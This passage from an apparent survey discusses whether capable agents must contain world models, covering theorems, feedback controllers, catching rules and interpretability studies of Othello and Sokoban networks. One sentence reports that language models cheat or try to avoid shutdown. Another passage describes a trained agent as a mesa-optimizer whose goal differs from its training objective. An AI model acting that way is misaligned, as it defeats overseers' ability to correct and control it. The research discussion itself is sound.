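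For example, suppose the agent reaches the bottleneck with probability at least 0.9, the gap is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.8, so value counts for 20% less with each step of delay. Suppose also that the agent's expected value is at most 0.05 below the best achievable in either environment. If the bottleneck comes one step after the start, always choosing wrongly there would lose at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The agent can therefore choose wrongly at most 0.05/0.36, or 13.9%, of the time.

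So the unit sends "open" at least 86.1% of the time if the wiring is normal and at most 13.9% of the time if it is swapped. Its commands depend only on its memory and its goal, so the probability distribution of its memory must differ between the two cases by a *total variation distance* of at least 0.861 − 0.139, or about 0.72. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the two kinds of building are equally common, someone who knew both distributions and looked at the memory once could identify the wiring correctly at least 86% of the time.

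In general, if *ρ* is the probability of reaching the bottleneck, *γ* the discount factor, *v* the gap, *ε* the shortfall, and *t* and *t′* the times at which the agent reaches the bottleneck in the two environments,

distance ≥ 1 − *ε*/(*ργᵗv*) − *ε*/(*ργᵗ′v*)

(Yamin and colleagues state this for a common starting state. Their proof treats each environment separately, though, so it also covers a lamp that differs at the start.)

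The bound weakens as the bottleneck moves further into the future, because later mistakes are discounted more heavily. With the same numbers, it falls to 0.32 if the bottleneck comes after five steps, and it guarantees nothing if the bottleneck comes after seven. With a discount factor of 0.99, it stays above zero for 149 steps. So the theorem applies to distant outcomes only if the agent's goal gives them enough weight.

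The shortfall is also measured against a policy that acts correctly from the start, as if it knew the wiring. An agent can come close to that policy's performance only if it can learn the wiring, with little loss, before it reaches the bottleneck. Without the lamp or some other early clue, no unit could satisfy the theorem's premise.

Information can also survive outside the agent. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies observations that guarantee something about the past, such as the folded corner of a page. The paper proves that a history containing such an observation can be shortened without losing any information about the next observation. In one experiment, simple learning agents searched a grid for a goal. Agents with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than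 agents with 64 weights per action and no visible path.

This doesn't contradict Yamin and colleagues, because a visible trace makes the two situations look different. If the electrician leaves a chalk mark beside the sensor where the unit can see it, the unit doesn't have to remember the lamp. An agent in a digital workspace could also write what it has learned to a file and read it later. A researcher who examined only the agent's network before it read the file back might not find the information.

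### From a different memory to decoded dynamics

A single bit recording the lamp's colour satisfies the theorem, but it is hardly a model of a heating system. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition under which someone can decode the local dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action in the current situation.

The condition concerns an additional family of goals that test one-step predictions, such as "be at 18 °C in an hour". For every such goal and every action, it must be possible to compute from the agent's memory how valuable the action is, with an error of at most *ε*_val. The goals must also cover all the relevant questions about the next state, to within *ε*_span. Then a decoder exists that takes in the memory and an action and returns the next-state probabilities. The error in any of the tested averages is at most

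2(*ε*_val + *ε*_span)

If the values are accurate to 0.02 and the goals cover every question exactly, the error is at most 0.04.

Yamin and colleagues assume that the agent's memory supplies the value of each action for each goal, and their result follows almost immediately. The value of opening the valve, for the goal of being at 18 °C in an hour, is the probability that opening it leads to 18 °C, so a memory that supplies all these values also supplies the probabilities. The result depends on having the values, because Richens and colleagues found that the *choices* of an agent with only one-step goals reveal no transition probability. But good performance doesn't guarantee that an agent's memory supplies the values.

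The decoder may also contain most of the knowledge. If only two wirings are possible, the decoder can include a full description of the building under each, and the agent's memory need only supply the bit that selects one. The decoder's existence then shows that the memory identifies the environment, but the description of how the environment works may be only in the decoder.

### A fork with swapped controls

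Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and its goal, the end of one of the arms. In half the environments, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01.

The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each. They then trained a probe to tell, from the agent's internal state at the fork, whether the controls were swapped. A separate decoder predicted the agent's next position from its internal state and action. The last column compares this decoder's error rate at the fork with the error rate from always guessing the most common next position.

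| Agent | Success rate | Probe, first visit | Probe, later visits | Decoder error (guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, also sees its past actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |

A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from one step to the next. The agents with memory tried an arm, saw which way they moved, and remembered the result when they returned to the fork. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by committing to one arm, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. A memoryless agent that received the type of environment as an input succeeded every time. A recurrent agent with the same input succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents'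 failures may be due more to training than to the hidden controls.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test its bound. No agent can know anything about the controls on its first visit to the fork, so none can match an agent that knows them closely enough to satisfy the theorem's premise. The differences in memory appear on later visits, which an agent that knew the controls would never make. Still, the probe results are good evidence that these networks stored a hidden fact once their observations had revealed it.

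### Prediction as betting

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent's memory must hold if the agent has to make many predictions well. Each prediction is about a *test*, which is a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. For example, the actions could be keeping the valve open for three hours, and the results could be all final readings of at least 20 °C. The agent bets on whether one of those results will occur, the environment carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

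If the result has probability *p* given the history, let *m* be the distance of *p* from one half, and *w* the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

With *p* = 0.8, the better bet wins 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so an agent that always makes the worse bet has a regret of 0.75. With *p* = 0.5, regret is always zero, so we learn nothing about the agent from the test.

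Suppose two histories end with the same reading, but the room will reach 20 °C with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it bets "yes" with the same probability *q* after both. It therefore makes the worse bet with probability 1 − *q* after the first and *q* after the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average regret is 0.375 whatever *q* is. Any agent that does better must have different memories after the two histories.

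Nayebi's theorem extends this to an average over many pairs of histories and many tests. For example, if the average regret is 0.03, memory can merge two histories that require opposite bets, at odds at least this uneven, in at most 8% of cases. Requiring a low average regret is more realistic than assuming success at every goal, as Richens and colleagues do. But the guarantee is weaker, because an agent can ignore rare or rarely tested situations, such as the signs of a pipe about to burst, and still have a low average regret.

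Even perfect bets do not reveal the probabilities. Suppose a hidden switch determines whether every later reading will be 0 or 1, and 0 is the likelier. The best bet on any test is the same whether the probability of 0 is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the number, an onlooker has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds. The agent switches to the lottery when its odds exceed *p*, much as the agent of Richens and colleagues switches at a certain number of successes. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of *r*, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

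2*r* + 1/(4*K*²)

With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.0225, which means a typical error of up to 0.15. If the predictions also change from step to step by a linear rule, and the agent does well on a suitable set of slightly longer tests, Nayebi can recover that rule, which is closer to a model of the dynamics.

### A bet that changes nothing

In Nayebi's set-up, the agent bets through a *report bit*, an extra output that the environment ignores. The environment then executes the actions that the test prescribes, so the agent controls nothing and is only a forecaster in the theorem. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts.

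An agent can do that, but ordinary steering doesn't reward it. A control unit succeeds if the room reaches 20 °C, even if it would not have predicted this. The tests may also prescribe actions that no sensible controller would take. The premise contains much of the conclusion, as with the either-or orders of Richens and colleagues, though their agent at least has to bring about the trials.

The gap closes when a command amounts to a bet on something hidden. In the building with uncertain wiring, sending "open" is a bet that the wiring is normal, and the room gets cold if it isn't. Yamin and colleagues' theorem covers such cases without a report bit. To apply Nayebi's result to a steering task, someone would have to show that the task contains enough such decisions.

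### What two good memories have in common

Nayebi also compares the memories of different agents. Suppose two agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, which include one for every distinction that matters, and both memories are *minimal*, meaning that they never separate histories for which all the clear-cut bets are the same. Then the memories divide histories into exactly the same groups. One agent might store normal and swapped wiring as 0 and 1 and the other as 5 volts and 2 volts, but a fixed dictionary translates between the two codes in both directions. This is called agreement up to *invertible recoding*, and it does not make either code easy to find from outside.

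Minimality is a strong assumption, as it was in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem. For example, a unit that also stores the date of its last service is not minimal.

Another of Nayebi's results, "informational modularity", applies when the tests fall into several groups, say some about temperature and others about water pressure. Low regret then limits how often memory can merge histories that matter to each group. A single memory with all the information mixed together can satisfy this limit as well as one with a compartment for each group, so despite its name, the result does not show that the system contains the separate model in Wentworth's conjecture.

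### Recovering hidden dynamics from behaviour

Two other results extend the extraction method of Richens and colleagues to hidden states. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes recovers the transition probabilities between hidden states. The agent may randomize its choices, but its failure rate δ must be below one half. Otherwise, an agent that chose between two bets by tossing a coin could qualify, and its choices would reveal nothing. With 25 trials, a true probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for the deterministic agent in a fully observed environment.

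This holds even if every state produces the same observation. Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the hidden states, so the agent may succeed without any sign that it has. After its first action, which chooses the bet, the agent can act at random and still do as well as any policy, because the goals have no deadline and random actions eventually bring about all the required trials. To choose the right bet, it needs the transition probability and some arithmetic, but it does not need to remember any observation.

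Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals are about observations rather than states, and might fail if speed counted. An agent that always gets the same reading can pursue observation goals optimally without knowing anything about the states behind them. The theorem therefore shows what an agent must have learned beforehand to succeed at some unusual goals, but not what its memory must track as it works.

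Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, start with an agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals and extract a model of its observations, meaning which readings are likely to follow which actions. They assume that someone can reset the environment, recreate a given history and query the agent again from the same point. The resets can be imperfect. Accepting histories that lead to roughly the intended belief adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples required.

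Cifuentes's method therefore recovers more about the world and tolerates some failure, but it requires someone to set goals about states that the agent may never be able to identify. Goyal and Yadav's method does not recover the hidden states, and it requires control over the environment. Such control is realistic for a software agent in a simulated workspace that engineers can restart from a saved copy, but much less realistic for a building in winter.

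### One distant variable

As Nayebi acknowledges, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The conjecture in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* is about steering distant parts of the world, which a system can do with a single target for a single variable.

The room with the integrator shows that such a target tests little. Once the room is on target, the sensor reads zero error in every building, but the right valve position depends on the heat from the computers, *d*, and the strength of the radiator, *b*. By the same reasoning as with the swapped wires, a unit that sees only the error must have a memory that also differs between buildings, as the integrator's does.

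The unit needs even this much only if the error has to fall to zero. Under proportional feedback, a small error remains and sets how far the valve closes, so the unit needs no memory.

Since the integrator stores only the ratio of *d* to *b*, its memory is the same in a building with *d* = *b* = 1 as in one with *d* = *b* = 2. Suppose the owner also wants to switch to 22 °C and have the valve go straight to its new resting position. If both rooms lose heat at the rate *a* = 1, the valve has to settle 1 unit more open than its usual position in the first building and at its usual position in the second. A unit that can do this in both buildings has to store more than the ratio.

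## Steering without a separate model

Wentworth's conjecture says that the model is a distinct component of the system, which none of the theorems so far guarantees. The conjecture could still hold for capable systems in practice, so its critics have looked for systems that steer well without such a component. Their examples range from a part of a steam engine to a deliberately tangled computer program.

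### The Watt governor

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another one. James Watt's governor counteracts this. A gear connects the engine's flywheel to an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the rising arms partly close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and open the valve again.

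In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that cognition might not need representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computing governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the target, calculate the right valve position, move the valve and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder thought "representation" was the wrong concept for a relationship this close. He added that the angle of the arms doesn't properly correlate with the speed, since it lags whenever the speed changes.

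In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel answers that a state represents something if another part of the system uses it as a stand-in. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve's linkage could use. A lag only makes the representation slightly out of date, and one thing can stand in for another while the two affect each other.

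Bechtel is right that the arms' angle is an encoded variable. But the governor has no separate model, because no part of it represents what the engine would do if the valve were open or compares possible valve positions.

It is also not a very exact controller. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations, which imply that the engine settles at the speed

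*ω* = *c*/√*G*

where *G* is the load from the looms and *c* depends only on how the engine and governor are built. A load that is 10% heavier slows the engine by nearly 5%. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, stresses that the governor doesn't hold the speed constant, as many textbooks claim. What it does is match the supply of steam to the load. Like the room under proportional feedback, the engine ends up slightly off target, so the governor is no exception to the internal model principle, which concerns errors that vanish. It does show that useful control is possible without a separate model.

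Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg also show how easily an observer can attribute a model to the governor. They treat the arms' angle as a noisy reading of a hidden state that quickly returns to the right angle for the current load. With convenient choices of constants, reducing this model's prediction errors gives the same equation as ordinary mechanics. They call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the model's noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and correspond to no part of the machine. As with the doorstop, the fact that an observer can attribute a model to the governor is not evidence that it contains a separate one.

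### Robots that react

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles that are even simpler than the governor. One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each wheel. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. Only two wires connect its sensors to its motors, although an onlooker might think it knows where the lamp is.

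Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real robots on a similar principle. He argued that a robot does better to keep looking at the world than to maintain an internal description of it. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Its parts coordinated largely by responding to physical events. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something came between the fingers.

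The usual reply is that such machines work only while their sensors can detect what they respond to. The vehicle fails if a wall blocks the lamp's light. Bechtel mentions the view that some tasks, such as long-range planning, are "representation hungry" because the things that matter are absent when the agent has to decide. Toto, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, stored a network of landmarks to find its way back to places it had visited.

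This reply is convincing for absent things but not for all distant ones. A system can constantly observe a variable that is far away in Wentworth's sense. The control unit in the cellar has a sensor on the top floor, so it can react to that room's temperature much as the vehicle reacts to the lamp.

### Catching a ball

The physicist Seville Chapman found a rule that lets a baseball fielder reach the place where a ball will land without predicting where that is. The rule uses the tangent of the ball's elevation angle, which is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

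Suppose the ball leaves the bat at eye level, flies for a time *T* and moves horizontally at speed *v*. Without air resistance, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a fielder at the landing point, its horizontal distance is *v*(*T* − *t*). Dividing one by the other gives

tan(elevation) = *gt*/(2*v*)

which rises at a steady rate. The table shows this for a ball that flies for four seconds and lands 40 metres from the batter.

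| Fielder | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at the landing point | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Stands 10 m too far back | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Stands 10 m too far forward | 0.74 | 1.96 | Ball directly overhead |
| Starts 10 m too far back and runs forward at 2.5 m/s | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

A fielder who runs so that a fly ball appears to rise at a steady speed will meet it, without estimating its actual speed, the strength of gravity or the landing point. This means running forward if the rise is slowing down and backward if it is speeding up. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes a second rule, for balls that fly to one side: the fielder runs so that the ball seems to move in a straight line. Neither rule requires predicting where the ball will be.

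There is good evidence that people do something like this. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their running speed so that the rise stayed almost steady. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) uses the rule to explain why fielders have trouble with some very high hits, whose spin bends their path away from the simple curve the rule depends on. But running paths alone can't show whether fielders follow the rule or predict the landing point. As the last row of the table shows, a fielder who predicted the landing point and ran there at a constant speed, arriving just in time, would also see a steady rise.

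In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) looked for a case where the two explanations differ. Twelve people in virtual reality ran to intercept balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10% weaker or stronger. Chapman's rule doesn't include the strength of gravity, but a catcher who predicts the flight and assumes normal gravity will make systematic mistakes. Under stronger gravity, such a catcher would expect a flight of 3.5 seconds to last 3.85. The participants' paths and timing fitted a predictive model that assumes normal gravity.

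This suggests that catchers rely on a built-in value for gravity, though the task favoured prediction because the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and participants had to press a button when they thought it had come down. The predictive model is also very small. It has a few formulas with two constants, gravity and the ball's size, and everything else comes from what the catcher sees at that moment. These formulas need not be a separate component that other parts of the brain use.

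Chapman's rule also guides how a fielder runs, but Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that it doesn't cover whether the ball is catchable. They report that people don't use the rule to judge this. A fielder who has to decide which balls to chase also needs to know something about his own top speed. This fits the theorems of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent with more kinds of task reveals more knowledge.

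The task alone doesn't determine a system's structure, so engineers can choose whether to build in an explicit model. *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) describes robot catching both with a controller that plans using an explicit model and with a learned policy that has no such built-in planner.

### Reach without adaptation

The governor and the fielder respond to feedback. Commenters on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* also looked for things that affect distant parts of the world without feedback. A nuclear bomb changes everything for kilometres around. A pathogen can make people cough all over the world. A computer could run a script that waits 24 hours and then uses an unknown flaw in Linux to take over machines across the internet. None of these contains a world model or a search process.

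The bomb may not meet the conjecture's premise, which requires a small set of final states, because it leaves its surroundings in any of a vast number of disordered states. It also does the same thing wherever it is, so one commenter suggested that the theorem should count only actions specific to the starting situation. That would exclude the bomb, but not the governor, whose valve position depends on the engine's speed.

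The same commenter argued that the other two examples aren't robust. The pathogen succeeds until people become immune or invent a vaccine, and the script succeeds until someone fixes the flaw. A system that could model and plan would look for another flaw.

Another reply is that such a script probably exists only if a programmer, who has a world model, wrote it, because hardly any of the possible states of a computer include one. Another commenter objected that hardly any arrangements of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms include a programmer either. A script is much simpler than a person, so it should be more likely to form by chance.

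Adding "robustly" is a reasonable way to exclude the pathogen and the script, but it can make the conjecture impossible to refute. Any system without a model will fail against some disturbance, and a defender can always say afterwards that the system wasn't robust enough. That standard would also exclude people, since a sufficiently clever opponent can defeat them. If "robustly" means succeeding against every disturbance, the conjecture is true only because no system meets its premise.

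The conclusion carries a similar danger. The commenter who proposed the besieged thermostat wrote that any internal process that let it predict and counteract the world's effects would be a world model "by definition". Under that definition, the conjecture does not imply that the model is a separate component. Wentworth's own definition avoids this problem by requiring a narrow interface.

The conjecture has content only if someone specifies the disturbances before looking at the system. For the heated room, the list might include a clogged radiator, an open window and a new bank of computers. An integrator eventually corrects for all of these without a separate model, so the conjecture is false for this list. If the list also includes an opponent who studies the unit and changes tactics, the integrator fails, and a unit with a model and a planner might do better. Wentworth accepts extra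 conditions like robustness but says that a judge has to decide whether they are too restrictive. He allows a proof to use any realistic framework, but requires a disproof to show that nothing much like the claim is true.

### Models in the maker

Natural selection is a harder case. A species can spread across a continent, change every place it colonises, and adapt to opposition over many generations. If the whole lineage counts as the system, it steers distant places robustly but slowly. One commenter thought that the lineage has a sort of world model, since its DNA fits the world, and that it plans in a very short-sighted way, but was uneasy about both descriptions.

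In another example from the same discussion, a computer builds simple robots that collect a resource, and each day it makes more robots like the previous day's best. Neither the robots nor the computer has an obvious model or planner. To speed up progress, an engineer could have the computer use video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any proposed robot would do, then search for the design with the best prediction. The system would then have a separate model and a search process. The commenter offered this as a case where that familiar architecture arises as a way to improve performance, but doubted that every process in nature would arrive at the same one.

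In some versions of the conjecture, a model held by the system's maker also counts. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* summarises Garrabrant's 2019 version as allowing the optimiser to be in a look-up table's causal history instead of in the table. The programmer's knowledge would then explain the script, and Watt's knowledge would explain the governor.

This version is more plausible but much less useful to someone examining a finished AI system. If the training process did all the modelling, the trained network might contain only the resulting rules. An engineer would then find no world model in it and no search process to redirect. The network also could not work out new rules for an unfamiliar situation unless training continued. If natural selection made the system, the wider conjecture holds only if natural selection counts as having a model.

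### How size rules out look-up tables

With ten possible observations at each step, a look-up table for 20 steps has to cover 10²⁰ histories. Storing even one bit per history, enough to choose between two actions, would take 12.5 million terabytes. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about six million times less.

A table could omit histories that never occur, so *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests robustness as a second way to exclude tables. For any finite table, there may be a wider class of environments with histories that the table doesn't cover.

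*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from February 2025, calculates how large a table has to be. Suppose someone sends questions to a closed box and gets correct answers. If the box contains a table, the table must store every question and answer. With the most compact code for the entries, *N* different questions with *N* different answers take up at least

2*N* log₂(2*N*) bits

If the program in the box is a million bits long, about 31,400 correct answers are enough to show that it isn't just a table. Repeated answers can be stored in fewer bits, so a tester should choose questions with varied answers.

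The result has two limits. First, the program may be computing a different function that happens to agree on the questions asked. Second, it may still use a table as one of its parts. For example, to square a number's last digit, it could isolate the digit and look up its square in a ten-row table. A program can also calculate where to look without storing the question. The post's author agreed in the comments that ruling out every use of a table would depend on how many different answers are possible. A control unit that can only open or shut a valve has only two possible answers, so this test can reveal almost nothing about it.

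A successful policy of limited size must therefore exploit some regularity, but not necessarily one that describes the world. The integrator compresses an unlimited history of temperature readings into one number, and the left-hand wall rule for mazes can be written in one line, yet neither contains a map.

### Many local rules

A policy might also compress its behaviour into many rules, each covering a small range of situations. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post from March 2026, proposes that large language models work this way. Each circuit is a short computation that does one job. A model stores an enormous number of them in overlapping form, selects the ones that suit the situation, and passes results from one to the next.

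The author's evidence is mostly informal. Language models often seem to try one strategy after another, without using the details of a failed attempt to design the next. When they cheat or try to avoid being shut down, they seem to take opportunities as they come up rather than follow a larger plan. If this is right, safety training could in principle check circuits one by one and remove the bad ones. One commenter doubted that this would make a model safe in situations unlike those in training.

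The commenters mainly object that short circuits can add up to something very different from a table. Logic gates are simple too, but enough of them can run any program. A later step in a language model can also use internal states from earlier steps, so it receives much more information than the written words alone. The author concedes that long written reasoning may let so many circuits work in sequence that the argument no longer matters.

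*Understanding Transformers via Ngram Statistics* reports that rules based on short sequences of preceding words matched up to 79% of a model's top predictions on a collection of simple stories. But the researchers chose the matching rule for each prediction after the model had made it, and they present the result as a description, not an explanation. The result doesn't show that the network contains those rules.

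*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Like "robustly", "sufficiently similar" needs to be defined beforehand. Otherwise, any success on a new problem can count as proof that the training data contained something similar.

Local rules and a world model can also coexist, since a model could consist of many small circuits. Whether the model is separate depends on whether other parts of the system share it. Suppose a building's control unit detects that a pipe is blocked. If all its plans use one model of the building, changing the model once corrects all of them, whereas if it has a separate rule for each situation, every rule that involves the pipe has to change.

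### Flint's entangled program

Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, attacked the conjecture from another side. Instead of looking for a system with no modelling at all, Flint described a program that mixes modelling with planning so thoroughly that it never stores its current view of the world. It starts with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Pick several possible world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it meets the modelling objective, such as fitting past observations.
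3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models with better scores.

For example, suppose the right valve position for tonight is 4, 6 or 8, depending on how much heat the pipe loses. Based on past readings, their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size. A conventional program would calculate and store the probabilities, then choose the weighted average of the positions, 7. Flint's program picks one possibility at a time, scores it, moves the planned position a little towards it and discards it. Possibilities with higher scores move the plan further, so with small enough steps it also settles near 7. At the end, the memory contains the plan but no record of how likely each kind of pipe is.

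This program is a good counterexample to the claim that a planner must store its beliefs, but less clearly one to the claim that a planner needs a distinct modelling component. It still generates models and scores them, and someone who recorded the scores over many rounds could reconstruct the probabilities. Flint suspected that further mixing could hide even this division, but didn't give a construction.

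The two programs also need enough time to reach the same plan, as Flint acknowledged. If a world model consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible models, and a random choice will rarely be the best one. Flint's program also has to restart its search whenever its goal changes, while a conventional program can reuse its stored model. Wentworth's theorem, in which a regulator stores a summary before it learns its task, similarly depends on the regulator having to handle many tasks. With a single fixed goal, a program has no need to reuse a model, and storing the finished plan may take less memory than storing a model.

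Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such a program must separate modelling from planning. The single example of the robot builder with a trained predictor suggests that efficiency can favor this separation, but a general proof would also have to rule out efficient programs that nobody has thought of yet.

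## Models found inside trained networks

The theorems do not show what training produces, so some researchers examine the insides of trained networks. A network contains two kinds of numbers. Training sets the *weights*, which then stay fixed, and the network computes new *activations* as inputs arrive.

Researchers usually look for a model by first training a probe on the network's activations and comparing it with a second probe that gets only the network's raw input. They then alter the activations to encode a different value and check whether the network behaves as though the world had changed. If a heating unit encodes an outdoor temperature of 5 °C and someone changes the encoded value to −5 °C, the valve should open further.

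It also matters whether researchers find a state, a plan or dynamics. Suppose the unit has to bring the room to 20 °C by seven o'clock. It might encode the room's current temperature, 14 °C, or a plan to open the valve at five. It might also contain the dynamics, the fact that an open valve warms the room by three degrees an hour. The unit could have a plan without the dynamics, because the plan could come from a printed card. Dynamics are also harder to find, since they may be in the weights, which a probe doesn't read. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying language models, similarly distinguishes information about the future, the computation that produces it, and evidence that the information guides a choice.

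### The Othello network

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known early example, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on the board game Othello. The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes could recover the whole board from its activations. When the researchers edited the encoded board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

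This is good evidence that the network encodes and uses the present state of the game, which follows exactly from the moves it has already received. The network doesn't try to win, so it doesn't steer any variable, and its success doesn't test robustness to disturbances.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that does steer. The agent plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable.

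The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, and each update is called a *tick*. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the next state. It learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves.

For each square, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could work out the correct answers only after watching the rest of the game.

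Each probe read the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 weights, far too few for it to solve the puzzle on its own. They did much better than probes that read the board directly. Also giving them the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes that connect boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, often several at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the first route is blocked, and the agent replaces it with a longer one or assigns the box to another target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving.

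To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates for 200 levels of each type, with random patterns of about the same size for comparison.

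| Layer | Agent takes long route | With random patterns | Box takes long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The intervention marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. This suggests that the altered numbers feed into planning and don't just trigger particular moves. Evidence from training supports this too. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, and the copies that gained most from extra thinking time were also those whose plans the probes could read best.

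The agent steers the final position of each box, which may be many moves away, but it can see every box throughout. Its planning also coped with some changes not seen in training, such as extra boxes and walls that appeared or vanished during a level, though the rules of movement never changed. The probes found a plan, which includes predictions of where the boxes will go if the agent carries it out, but not a transition function, which would also cover moves the agent doesn't intend to make.

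### Dynamics in the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found part of a transition function in the weights of another agent with the same design. They first showed that the agent's plan can be read without a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, each with one number for every square, and 59 of them hold plans. A high number for a square in one of these 59 channels might mean, for example, that a box there will go right.

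When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels' memory lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing that of 37 random plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. In a separate test on 10,000 moves, the researchers tried to make the agent take a different action of their choice. Changing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for interventions with a probe. For the agent's own movement, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using a probe worked 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

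The weights that connect these channels encode the dynamics. If the "right" channel is high on one square, certain weights raise the same channel on the next square to the right, which encodes the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Similar weights extend routes backwards from the targets, and others let a route turn. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes would push the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

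The researchers also used this explanation to modify the network. They had trained it only on 10 × 10 boards, and longer routes tended to fade before they were complete. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network could solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can learn dynamics that nobody built in, but it isn't clear evidence for a separate model in Wentworth's sense. The same weights encode the effect of a push and extend the plan, and the numbers in the plan channels also help determine which route the network selects. No component predicts the result of a push for another component to use. The network is closer to Flint's program, which mixes modelling with planning, although the network's parts turned out to be easy to interpret.

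Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Its goal differs slightly from the training objective. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the plan channels don't count steps. The agent still usually takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target.

### Looking ahead in chess

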